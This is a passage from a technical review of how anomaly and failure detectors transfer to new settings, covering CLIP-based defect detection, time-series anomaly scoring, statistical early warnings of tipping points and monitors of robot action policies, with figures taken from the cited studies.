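These are worst-case results, since an algorithm must handle the hardest case that the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data are easier, which may be why detectors often do well on benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also have a positive result for a finite number of normal sources, which is closer to what engineers face. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal source, a single rule is close to the best both on normal inputs and on every novel source that might accompany it.

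Transfer is difficult because all these assumptions are about a particular setting. An engineer can't use the safe distance for photographs of screws to set one for pump vibrations, which are measured in different units and vary for different reasons. The algorithm can be reused in a new field, but the engineer has to justify the assumption again. Fang and colleagues recommend designing different algorithms for different scenarios.

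### New but harmless, familiar but failing

Even a perfect novelty detector could be a poor failure detector. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data but mislabel an ordinary bear. An operator wants an alarm only for the bear, but a novelty-detection benchmark counts raising no alarm for the bear as correct.

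The risk depends on the system as well as the input, as with the cautious and careless agents at the ledge. One classifier can label a photograph correctly while another, trained on the same data, gets it wrong, even though the photograph is equally new to both.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research communities across many sources of error: ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among the predictions that remain after the detector discards the least trusted ones, averaged over all thresholds. None of the published methods they tested beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of error sources.

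For one classifier trained on small photographs of everyday things, softmax confidence worked better on unseen subtypes of known classes, where the remaining error averaged 7.0%, compared with 15.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. On entirely new classes from a similar dataset, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, with 21.9% compared with 23.8% for softmax. A classifier has no correct label available for a new class, so novelty and failure coincide there. Within known classes, it can still label an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

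Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons were probably unfair to softmax. At standard numerical precision, computers round many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among them. In one test, this rounding alone lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859.

One study finds that softmax confidence performs poorly and another ranks it first because they evaluate it on different tasks. The score reflects a classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose. That uncertainty is a weak sign of novelty and a fairly good sign of error, except when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

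One of the language tests by Li and colleagues shows how detecting novelty differs from detecting failure. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they found that over 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, passed as familiar. That is a very poor result for novelty detection. But SNLI uses the same task with slightly different material, and if the model answers those pairs correctly, an operator would not want an alarm.

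A factory example shows how much false alarms about harmless novelty can weaken a detector. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Two of the strongest, which score a product partly by its distance from normal images, had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.964. Efe and Temizel then dimmed some test images and zoomed out on others. The parts stayed the same, but the AUROCs fell to 0.681 and 0.623. Many flawless products now scored higher than a typical faulty one had before.

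Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier on normal images and on copies to which an AI image editor had added faults, such as a second pushpin in a compartment meant for one. It reached 0.932 on unaltered images and 0.925 under the same disturbances, even when it was trained without dimmed or zoomed images. They suggest that it learned the difference between normal and faulty objects under the same lighting and camera position.

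But this method requires a definition of failure from outside the detector, as do the safety filters that follow written instructions. A person described each correct product in writing, and a language model turned the description into a list of possible faults.

### Learning what damage looks like

The best evidence that a notion of "abnormal" can transfer comes from detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the picture. These lists reflect what an object is more than its condition, which makes it harder to detect damage by checking whether a picture is closer to "damaged object" than to "object".

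Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *AnomalyCLIP*, address this by adjusting the text. Each of their two prompts begins with 12 made-up "words", which are really lists of numbers that training can change. One prompt ends with "object" and the other with "damaged object". They tuned the prompts on labelled photographs of industrial products in which the damaged areas were marked, and left CLIP's original parameters alone. If s_d and s_n are the picture's similarities to the damaged and normal prompts, and τ is a scaling constant, then

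score = exp(s_d/τ) / (exp(s_d/τ) + exp(s_n/τ))

With similarities of 0.23 and 0.21 and a τ of 0.01, the score is 0.88. Applying the same formula to each small patch of the picture gives a map of where the damage is.

The prompts deliberately omit the object's name. Zhou and colleagues found that adding it, as in "damaged metal nut", gave similar or worse results, which fits the idea that the prompts capture damage in general.

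AnomalyCLIP is zero-shot on a new product, but unlike a novelty score, it needs examples of anomalies from elsewhere. *AnomalyVFM* (2026) removes this requirement by training only on automatically generated images. Its tests cover nine industrial and nine medical datasets.

Newer detectors have improved on AnomalyCLIP. *SCRA-CLIP* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compares each patch with its surroundings, because a patch can look normal alone and still break a repeating texture. The table gives AUROCs from the paper's comparison, in which AnomalyCLIP and SCRA-CLIP were each trained on one industrial dataset and tested on another or on medical scans.

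| Test images | CLIP | AnomalyCLIP | SCRA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisA (industrial) | 0.664 | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| MVTec AD (industrial) | 0.741 | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| BTAD (industrial) | 0.345 | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| Head CT scans | 0.565 | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| Brain MRI scans | 0.739 | 0.903 | 0.968 |

*Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that came first in 57 of 68 evaluations on 13 industrial and medical datasets. There has been little progress on some tests, though. WinCLIP, an early method with handwritten prompts, already scored 0.918 on MVTec AD, so CLIP apparently contained much of the notion of damage from the start.

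A score of 0.968 is remarkable for a detector moved from factory parts to brain scans. But its input is still a static picture, processed by the same network. Zhou and colleagues explain the result by visual resemblance, since scratches on different metal parts look alike, and so do tumours on different organs. The detector may have learned to spot a local break in an otherwise regular surface, a pattern that happens to matter in both fields. That would support the moderate claim, with pictures of visible local defects as the family.

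The choice of training data affects transfer, as it should if resemblance is the explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained AnomalyCLIP on colon polyps instead of industrial defects, its AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.955 on brain MRI scans but fell from 0.801 to 0.709 on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They attribute this to polyps looking more like brain tumours than like diseased lungs. VAND, a rival method trained on industrial defects, had an AUROC of 0.155 on the same X-rays, which means it usually gave healthy chests higher abnormality scores than infected ones.

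Novelty in X-rays can also be harmless. *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a detector that flagged metallic lines around a patient's body, which were unusual but not signs of disease.

The learned notion of damage fails when nothing looks damaged. Efe and Temizel found that AnomalyCLIP performed near chance on products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. For example, an undamaged bottle of orange juice with a picture of cherries on the label is wrong only because the label should match the juice. No general idea of damage includes that rule.

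Abnormality can also depend on the surroundings. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) gives the example of a runner, who is normal on a track but abnormal on a highway. The paper proves that if a network represents both scenes by the same numbers, no rule applied to those numbers can classify both correctly. The filter that could not distinguish two positions of a block in a maze failed for the same reason.

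Real networks rarely give two scenes exactly the same numbers, so the experiment is more informative than the proof. Mishra and colleagues retrained several CLIP-based detectors on synthetic images of such scenes and tested them on 1,026 real photographs. AnomalyCLIP scored 0.601, and the researchers' own model, which represents the subject and the surroundings separately, scored 0.802. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model used as a prompted judge with no training for the task, scored 0.731, higher than every retrained CLIP-based detector. The even smaller InternVL-1B scored only 0.445. For this kind of abnormality, broad knowledge of what belongs where seems more useful than a learned pattern of damage.

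### Anomalies in measurements over time

Sensor readings have no captions, so a detector can't learn from language what "damaged" looks like in them. A common method is to forecast the next readings from recent ones and use the size of the error as the anomaly score. Foundation models pretrained on many kinds of time series can do this for a machine that was not in their training data.

*RATFM* (2025) reports that such models outperformed existing methods zero-shot. Further training on series from other fields brought no substantial gain, but giving a model a similar series for reference improved its results on every measure. This may mean that the part of the skill that transfers across fields is already near its limit.

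Forecast errors can also miss the middle of a long anomaly. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that in industrial data, the error peaks at the boundaries of an anomaly. This is probably because the forecasts adapt. When a valve sticks, the model fails to predict the first odd readings, but soon the recent readings all include the fault and it predicts more of the same. According to the study, these models are therefore better suited to finding when behaviour changes. A change could be the start of a fault, a repair or a planned switch to another product, so an operator would still have to find out which.

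*Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of zero-shot transfer in this area. Its detector, TimeRCD, ranked first among foundation models in 38 of 64 comparisons across 16 datasets and four measures. It also ranked first in 35 of 64 comparisons against methods trained on the target data.

TimeRCD was stronger overall, but a much simpler score remained competitive on several of the datasets. This score is the variance of the readings within a sliding window, which rises when a system starts to fluctuate more. It did best where the labelled anomalies were themselves changes in variance. Anyone can compute it for any series of numbers without training a model.

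## Statistical warnings before a system tips

There is a mathematical reason to expect the variance of a measurement to rise before some kinds of collapse. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argues that the collapse of an overfished population and an abrupt change in the ancient climate can have similar warning signs, because very different systems behave alike near certain tipping points. The paper suggests that the idea may extend to asthma attacks, epileptic seizures and financial crashes.

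A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions causes a large shift in a system's state. Mathematically, it is a bifurcation, in which a resting state disappears or becomes unstable as some condition slowly changes.

### Critical slowing down

The number of fish in a lake is like the position of a ball in a valley. Cold weeks and outbreaks of disease push the ball up the sides, and it rolls back to the bottom. As fishing increases, the valley becomes shallower, until the bottom vanishes and the ball rolls into another valley, which represents a lake with few fish.

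Just before this happens, the ball may still be close to its usual position, so the average number of fish gives little warning. But the slopes are now gentle, so the ball takes longer to return after each push, which is called critical slowing down. The recovery rate λ falls towards zero as the tipping point approaches.

Most systems are too large or too valuable to push on purpose, but natural shocks push them all the time. Let x_t be the system's deviation from its resting state at time t. Without shocks, the deviation would shrink by a factor a = exp(−λΔt) between measurements taken Δt apart. With a random shock at every step,

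x_(t+1) = a·x_t + noise

The shock is independent of x_t, so the variances add. If V is the variance of x and σ² is the variance of the shocks, then V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − a²)

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *a*. The table compares two recovery rates, assuming daily measurements and shocks of variance 1.

| | Far from tipping | Close to tipping |
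|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate λ, per day | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| a, the autocorrelation | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of a shock left after three days | 13% | 73% |
| Variance | 1.33 | 5.26 |

The variance has roughly quadrupled although the shocks are no larger. As λ approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

To look for these changes in a real record, researchers usually remove any slow trend, calculate both statistics in a moving window and check whether they rise. They often measure the rise with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. If the variance goes 1, 2, 4, 3, it rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so τ is 0.67.

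The derivation also explains why the signal can transfer. In almost any smoothly changing system, the pull back toward a resting state is roughly proportional to the deviation when the system is close to that state. If the system has many variables, the combination that recovers most slowly dominates the fluctuations. The biology or physics then matters only through the size of the shocks, the units of measurement and λ, and the units cancel out of both a and τ. A lake and an ice sheet can therefore follow the same equation near a transition.

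This holds only under four conditions, according to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026). The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation at which a resting state loses its stability. The noise must be simple and weak. The data must be good and frequent enough to estimate recovery rates. Finally, the simplified equation must still apply, and conditions must keep changing slowly in one direction. Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets them.

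*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment on a whole lake that supports the theory. Researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

### A detector trained on invented systems

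Rising variance and autocorrelation do not show what kind of transition is coming. In a fold bifurcation, the system jumps to a distant state, as the fish population did. In a Hopf bifurcation, it begins to oscillate. In a transcritical bifurcation, two resting states exchange stability, usually without a jump.

Each type of tipping point has a simplest equation, called a normal form. For a fold it is dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the slowly changing condition and the system tips when μ reaches 0. Terms such as x² hardly matter while deviations from equilibrium are small. But as recovery slows, shocks push the system further from equilibrium, and these terms may leave traces that differ between types.

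Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to recognise such traces without data from real collapses. A program generated random pairs of equations describing two interacting quantities and searched them for bifurcations. For each bifurcation, it ran one noisy simulation that moved steadily towards it and another in which conditions stayed fixed.

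The network received only the part of each simulation before any transition, with the slow trend removed. It had to choose between fold, Hopf, transcritical and no transition. One version trained on 500,000 series of 500 points and another on 200,000 series of 1,500 points. On simulations held back from training, their F1 scores were 84.2% and 88.2%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of transitions caught.)

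Bury and colleagues then applied the network to six systems that were not in its training data, three simulated and three measured. They compared its AUROC with those of variance and autocorrelation.

| Test system | Data | Network compared with the two statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested population | Simulated | Much better |
| Predators and prey, two types of transition | Simulated | Much better on both |
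| Disease and opinions about vaccination | Simulated | Much better using opinions; all close to chance using infections |
| Loss of oxygen in the Mediterranean | 26 sediment series covering eight events | Much better |
| Heated tube that starts to oscillate | 19 experimental runs | Much better |
| Abrupt climate changes | Seven ancient records | Similar to autocorrelation, better than variance |

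This is zero-shot transfer from invented equations to data from mud, air and ice. The network also usually identified the right type of transition, although for the heated tube it favoured Hopf over fold only slightly more often than the reverse.

Bury and colleagues chose measured systems in which earlier studies had reported slowing down, so these were favourable cases. For the sediments and the climate, they simulated the comparison series without a transition, using a simple model fitted to the start of each record, so some of the network's success there may come from differences between real and simulated data. The tube is a cleaner test because its comparison series were real recordings at fixed voltages.

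The network had also learned a shortcut. Dablander and Bury pointed out in a letter that it depended on the particular filter used to remove the trend. In *Reply to Dablander and Bury* (2022), Bauch and Anand, two of the network's other developers, accepted this and advised using the same filter for training, testing and application. So a detector that transferred from equations to ice cores could fail on a familiar kind of system if the data were prepared differently.

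*Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) extends the approach to systems that change in discrete steps. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023) apply it to phase transitions in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) try to predict when an unfamiliar system will tip, which the original network could not do.

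Correctly predicting a transition's type and time would not establish that the transition is a failure. Bury and colleagues note that a fold can take an ecosystem into a collapsed state or a healthy one. For example, a lake's managers may welcome its change from murky to clear. People therefore have to define failure, as they do for the safety filters.

### Collapses without slowing down

One hard push, or an unlucky run of small ones, can knock the ball out of its valley even if the valley keeps its shape. In either case, λ does not fall beforehand, so there is no slowing down to detect. Scheffer and colleagues themselves list rare extreme events and sudden changes in conditions as causes of missed warnings.

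A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly for it to keep up, which is called rate-induced tipping. If someone slides a bowl slowly across a table, a marble inside stays near the bottom, but a sharp pull can throw the marble out even though the bowl's shape has not changed. Du Plessis and colleagues note that predicting this kind of tipping may require the system's current state, its equations and the likely future changes in conditions, which is much more information than a trend in one measurement. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) address this case with a neural network in *Deep Learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*.

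Growing shocks can be misleading because they raise the variance even when recovery has not slowed. With *a* fixed at 0.5, doubling the standard deviation of the shocks raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.33, about the same increase as in the earlier table. The autocorrelation stays at 0.5 because the recovery rate is unchanged.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016) reports no critical slowing down before market crashes but suggests that rising variability could still signal risk. If so, a detector that tracks variance could give useful warnings of both market crashes and fishery collapses, even if variance rises for unrelated reasons in each.

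### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Testing these signals on historical records chosen because they end in collapse introduces a bias. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake to one made in a criminal case whose guilty verdict the California Supreme Court reversed in 1968. An expert witness had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the matching defendant was innocent, even though an innocent person may also match in a population of millions.

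Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so the population was never approaching a bifurcation, but chance alone eventually drove some runs to extinction. They cut off 266 of these runs before the population crossed the threshold and calculated the usual statistics. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more in these runs than in a random sample of all the runs.

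A population rarely drifts far from its resting state, and when it does, it usually takes a quick series of steps in the same direction. Successive measurements are then unusually similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and the distance travelled raises the variance. Anyone who studied only the extinct populations would therefore conclude that the warning signals worked.

The ecologist John Drake replied that the bias might be useful. If chance collapses follow a recognisable pattern, it could perhaps be used to predict them, which most researchers had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this with a system that has only one resting state, so it cannot tip. The same pattern appeared when they selected the runs with large deviations. It accompanies any large deviation, including those from which the system returns.

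A more specific test did better in the original study. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of a system approaching a fold to each of the 266 runs, and none of the fits indicated an approaching bifurcation. They warn that the method could still be affected by the bias. Some of its protection against false alarms also comes from detecting a narrower class of transitions, which makes it less general.

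Experiments that keep every run, including those in which the system survives, avoid the problem entirely. Bury and colleagues partly addressed it by including time series without transitions, but they still chose their measured systems from cases with reported warning signals.

### Lakes and beehives

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long plankton records from nine lakes, whether or not a lake had tipped. They first checked the plant and animal plankton in each lake separately for a critical transition, which they defined as a fold. The signs of a fold included an abrupt change after a small change in conditions, two distinct states, and a delay in returning when conditions improved. Only four of the 18 cases showed this combination.

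They then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to these transitions and 242 that did not. Although they chose the method of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the transitioning lakes, most indicators did no better than chance. The best general method, which combined several plankton series, was right an estimated 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and the uncertainty ranges for both included 50%.

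The study also tested EWSNet, a neural network similar in approach to Bury's. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that EWSNet reliably predicted real transitions after training on simulated ones. On the lake data, it was right about 41% of the time.

On monthly data, a network trained on unscaled simulations detected 92% of transitions but raised false alarms on 80% of the other series. A version trained on scaled simulations detected 12% of transitions and raised false alarms on 23% of the other series. Their balanced accuracies are about 0.56 and 0.45, so scaling mostly changed how readily the network raised an alarm.

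EWSNet's developers, several of whom also worked on the lake study, recommend training it further on data resembling the target system. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step to test whether the network worked without it. They also point out that individual kinds of plankton may not slow down even when the wider community is about to tip. Choosing what to measure therefore requires knowledge of the particular lake, and a general detector was supposed to remove that need.

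Theory does predict slowing down before a honeybee colony collapses. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed three models of a bee colony and found that all of them collapse through a transcritical bifurcation as deaths among foraging bees increase. But in one-year simulations, neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a sustained, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. In 10,000-day simulations, a signal became detectable after about 1,600 days, whereas a colony infested with mites can collapse within one or two years.

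Proverbio and colleagues also examined temperature records from ten real hives. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by the trend in each statistic. Because there are only 25 pairs of a collapsed and a surviving hive, reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.04.

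| Statistic | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a hive collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that the results were poor because hive temperature is an imprecise measure of a colony's strength, deaths may increase too quickly for the theory to apply, and the natural fluctuations were already strongly correlated over time.

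The falling mean did slightly better in both sets of readings. It is also the least general of the three statistics, because it relies on bees heating their hive, which a weakening colony may do less.

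## Robot monitors that read the policy's internal state and actions

An engineer monitoring a robot can read every number the policy's network computes and every movement the policy plans. These signals come from the policy rather than the task, so a detector trained on them might keep working when the robot gets a task it has never done before.

### What there is to measure

A VLA outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the VLA takes in new images and outputs a new chunk. If a chunk covers ten steps and the robot carries out five of them, the last five actions of the old chunk and the first five of the new one are two plans for the same five steps. The two plans should roughly agree as long as the task is going well.

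VLAs differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA and π0-FAST pick symbols one at a time, each with a probability, as a language model picks words. They then convert the symbols into movements. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement, so running it twice on the same images can give two different chunks. OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, so its plans never overlap.

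A monitor can use the activations, the probabilities of the symbols, the spread among several action chunks drawn from the same images, the disagreement between successive chunks, or the size of the planned movements. Measuring the spread takes the most computation because the VLA has to produce extra chunks that the robot will never carry out.

### SAFE

*SAFE* uses the activations of the VLA's final layer, just before they become actions, and combines them into one list of numbers e_t for each cycle t. There are two versions of the detector. SAFE-MLP passes each list through a small network g, squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1 (the function σ), and adds up the values so far:

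s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

With values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 to 1.7. SAFE-LSTM uses a network that keeps information from one cycle to the next. Its score, s_t = σ(LSTM(e_1, …, e_t)), stays between 0 and 1 and can fall if the robot recovers.

The training penalty depends on the whole-rollout labels. For SAFE-MLP, it is s_t at every cycle of a successful rollout and t − s_t at every cycle of a failed one. The penalty is lowest when the value is 0 throughout every success and 1 throughout every failure.

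To test transfer to new tasks, the researchers withheld three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks. They also withheld three of the 13 tasks they gave a real Franka arm, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. In SimplerEnv, a second simulator with two robots, they withheld one of four tasks for each robot. The policy and the robot stayed the same throughout. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several choices of withheld tasks. Its last column shows the simpler method that did best on average in simulation, which stores activations from the training rollouts and measures whether new ones are closer to those from failed or successful rollouts.

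| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Stored examples, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Average in simulation | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
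| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

In simulation, SAFE performs almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones, although it beats the methods that use stored examples by only three or four points. The probabilities of the symbols, the closest measure here to a language model's confidence, do much worse, averaging between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks.

Results on the real robot arm are less encouraging than the headline average of 0.78, which covers only simulators. SAFE-MLP fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen tasks, losing about three-fifths of its margin over guessing, and no other method did better on the unseen tasks.

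*SAFE* did not test the larger changes of moving a detector to a different robot body or from simulation to a real robot. In SimplerEnv, the two robots ran separately trained copies of π0 whose activations had different meanings, so each robot needed its own detector.

### When a clock passes for a detector

SAFE-MLP adds up its outputs over a rollout, so its score can only rise, and longer rollouts tend to score higher. In LIBERO, a rollout ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so failures always last longest. Suppose a detector has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 in every cycle. A success that takes 20 cycles ends with a score of 10, and a failure that runs for 50 cycles ends with 25. Every failure would outscore every success, so the AUROC would be 1.0. SAFE-LSTM doesn't add up its outputs, but it could still learn to track how many cycles have passed.

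The researchers noticed this problem and, before scoring, cut all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. In SimplerEnv and on the real arm, all rollouts of a task already run for the same time. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the cut on another set of LIBERO tasks. Elapsed time alone caught every failure in the uncut rollouts, with false alarms on 10% of successes, but its AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 after the cut.

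A detector can also raise its AUROC by recognising which task the robot is doing. Suppose the robot fails 80 of 100 attempts at one task and 10 of 100 at another. A detector that gives every attempt at the first task the same high score and every attempt at the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.85 over the 200 attempts, though it can't separate failures from successes within either task. Jadhav and colleagues therefore compare failures only with successes at the same task. Measured this way, SAFE-MLP's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.80 on six sets of simulated tasks in which the lighting, the objects, the camera or the robot's wear changed without warning.

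With π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP raised the alarm on 40% of failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the warning must come from the scene, the instruction or the first plan. This result might therefore come partly from recognising hard tasks or hard scenes. Such a warning could be useful, for example if a cup is in an awkward place, but it predicts difficulty rather than detecting that something is starting to go wrong.

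### What is in the "failure zone"?

The main evidence that failures of different tasks have something in common is a t-SNE plot of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10, which places similar activations close together. Although the plot was made without using failure labels, activations from failed rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, the "failure zone". In the rollout with the pot, the points begin outside this region and enter it only when the robot drops the pot, which is too late to prevent the drop.

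The appendix of *SAFE* suggests that the zone is much less general than it seems. π0-FAST fails on these tasks mostly because its actions become unstable and the arm swings into odd positions outside the camera's view, so the zone mainly corresponds to a flailing arm. Rollouts of different tasks would become more alike once the arm is out of view.

OpenVLA fails differently, usually by freezing or shaking in one position partway through the task, and its failures form many small clusters with no common zone. SAFE still reached 0.73 on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, so a detector can transfer without a single failure zone. On the real arm, the picture showed no clear separation between failures and successes. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied and that their failures had no shared meaning, which is close to conceding the sceptical claim for those tasks.

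### ActProbe

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that activations mix what the scene looks like with what the policy is doing, so a small detector trained on them overfits to the training scenes. Their detector, ActProbe, instead computes two numbers from the planned actions alone.

The first is the temporal consistency error (TCE), which measures how much the VLA has changed its plan. Let each chunk contain H actions, of which the robot carries out s before the next chunk, and let each action consist of D numbers. Then

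TCE = (sum of squared differences between the old and new plans for the shared steps) / ((H − s) × D)

The second is the action chunk magnitude (ACM), the overall size of the new plan:

ACM = √(sum of the squares of all numbers in the new chunk)

In a simple example, each action is a single number, each chunk has four actions, and the robot carries out the first two. The old chunk is (1, 1, 2, 2), so its plan for the two steps it shares with the new chunk is (2, 2). If the new chunk is (2, 2, 1, 0), the plans agree, so TCE is 0, and ACM is √9 = 3. If the new chunk is (2, 4, 4, 0), TCE is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and ACM is √36 = 6. This second chunk departs from the old plan and has bigger movements, and ActProbe would probably give it a higher score.

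A small LSTM turns the sequence of these numbers into a probability of failure. It also receives the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the task's written description, so ActProbe uses more than its two signals.

Because time is an input, AUROCs for whole rollouts are hard to interpret when failed rollouts last longest. Huang and colleagues focus on the first quarter of each rollout, where this problem should matter less. In the table, RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen, and GR00T and π0.5 are two more VLAs.

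| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

SAFE-MLP and ActProbe perform about equally well on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks SAFE-MLP loses 12 points on average and ActProbe only two. This fits the idea that a detector can easily learn the scenes from activations, which is the sceptical claim applied to SAFE, and that the way a plan changes depends less on the objects on the table.

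But ActProbe's performance depends heavily on the written description. In tests on five categories of kitchen task, it averaged 0.77 with the correct description, 0.57 with one from a different category, and 0.67 with none, which is hardly better than SAFE-MLP's 0.66. The two signals may be general, but the level that should raise an alarm depends on the task. Presumably a large movement that is normal when opening a door is worrying when picking up a cup.

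### New policies and a new body

ActProbe's advantage should appear when the policy changes, because the commands that two VLAs send to the same arm, unlike their activations, are in the same units. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and used it zero-shot on π0.5 in the same simulated kitchen. The AUROC in the first quarter was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the category of task. This is better than chance in every category, but an operator would still miss many failures or get many false alarms.

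They then moved the detector from a simulated Franka arm to a real humanoid robot with two new picking tasks, so the body, environment and task changed together. They counted a trial as correct if the detector stayed silent during a success or raised the alarm during a failure. ActProbe got 6 of 12 trials right on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, SAFE-MLP got 2 and 3, and a third detector got 0 and 1.

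These results don't seem to show successful zero-shot transfer, although Huang and colleagues present them that way. Eleven correct answers out of 24 is about what random guessing would achieve. The third detector's single correct answer suggests that something else was wrong as well, because reversing all its answers would make it right 23 times. It may have given the same answer every time while nearly all the trials ended the other way. The thresholds came from simulated rollouts, and *SAFECAST* (2026) describes how thresholds for SAFE-style detectors become unreliable when scenes or instructions change. The ranking may therefore have transferred better than these counts suggest, but 24 trials are too few to tell.

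Retraining a detector that uses activations may be more practical than transferring it. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small real arms. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the VLA, so switching tasks also changed the network. Their own detector, trained on the activations from only ten runs, scored 0.62 on its first task and 0.54 after a switch. They then refitted its last layer after each run, using that run's outcome as the only label. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and unchanged detectors both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the refitted detector scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51.

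This isn't zero-shot, and the monitoring is poor for about 20 runs after every change. But it suggests that the new network's activations still contained a usable signal, and that the old final layer was combining them in the wrong way. The same thing happened to the detectors that failed to transfer between two sizes of Qwen3. On the first task, before anything had changed, the detector that kept refitting scored 0.56, lower than the unchanged one.

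### Counting only the alarms that come in time

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared both kinds of detector on the same rollouts. Gemini, a general vision-language model, marked the moment in each video when the robot's mistake first became apparent. Each detector's score is the share of failures it caught by that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random from the start would score 0.20.

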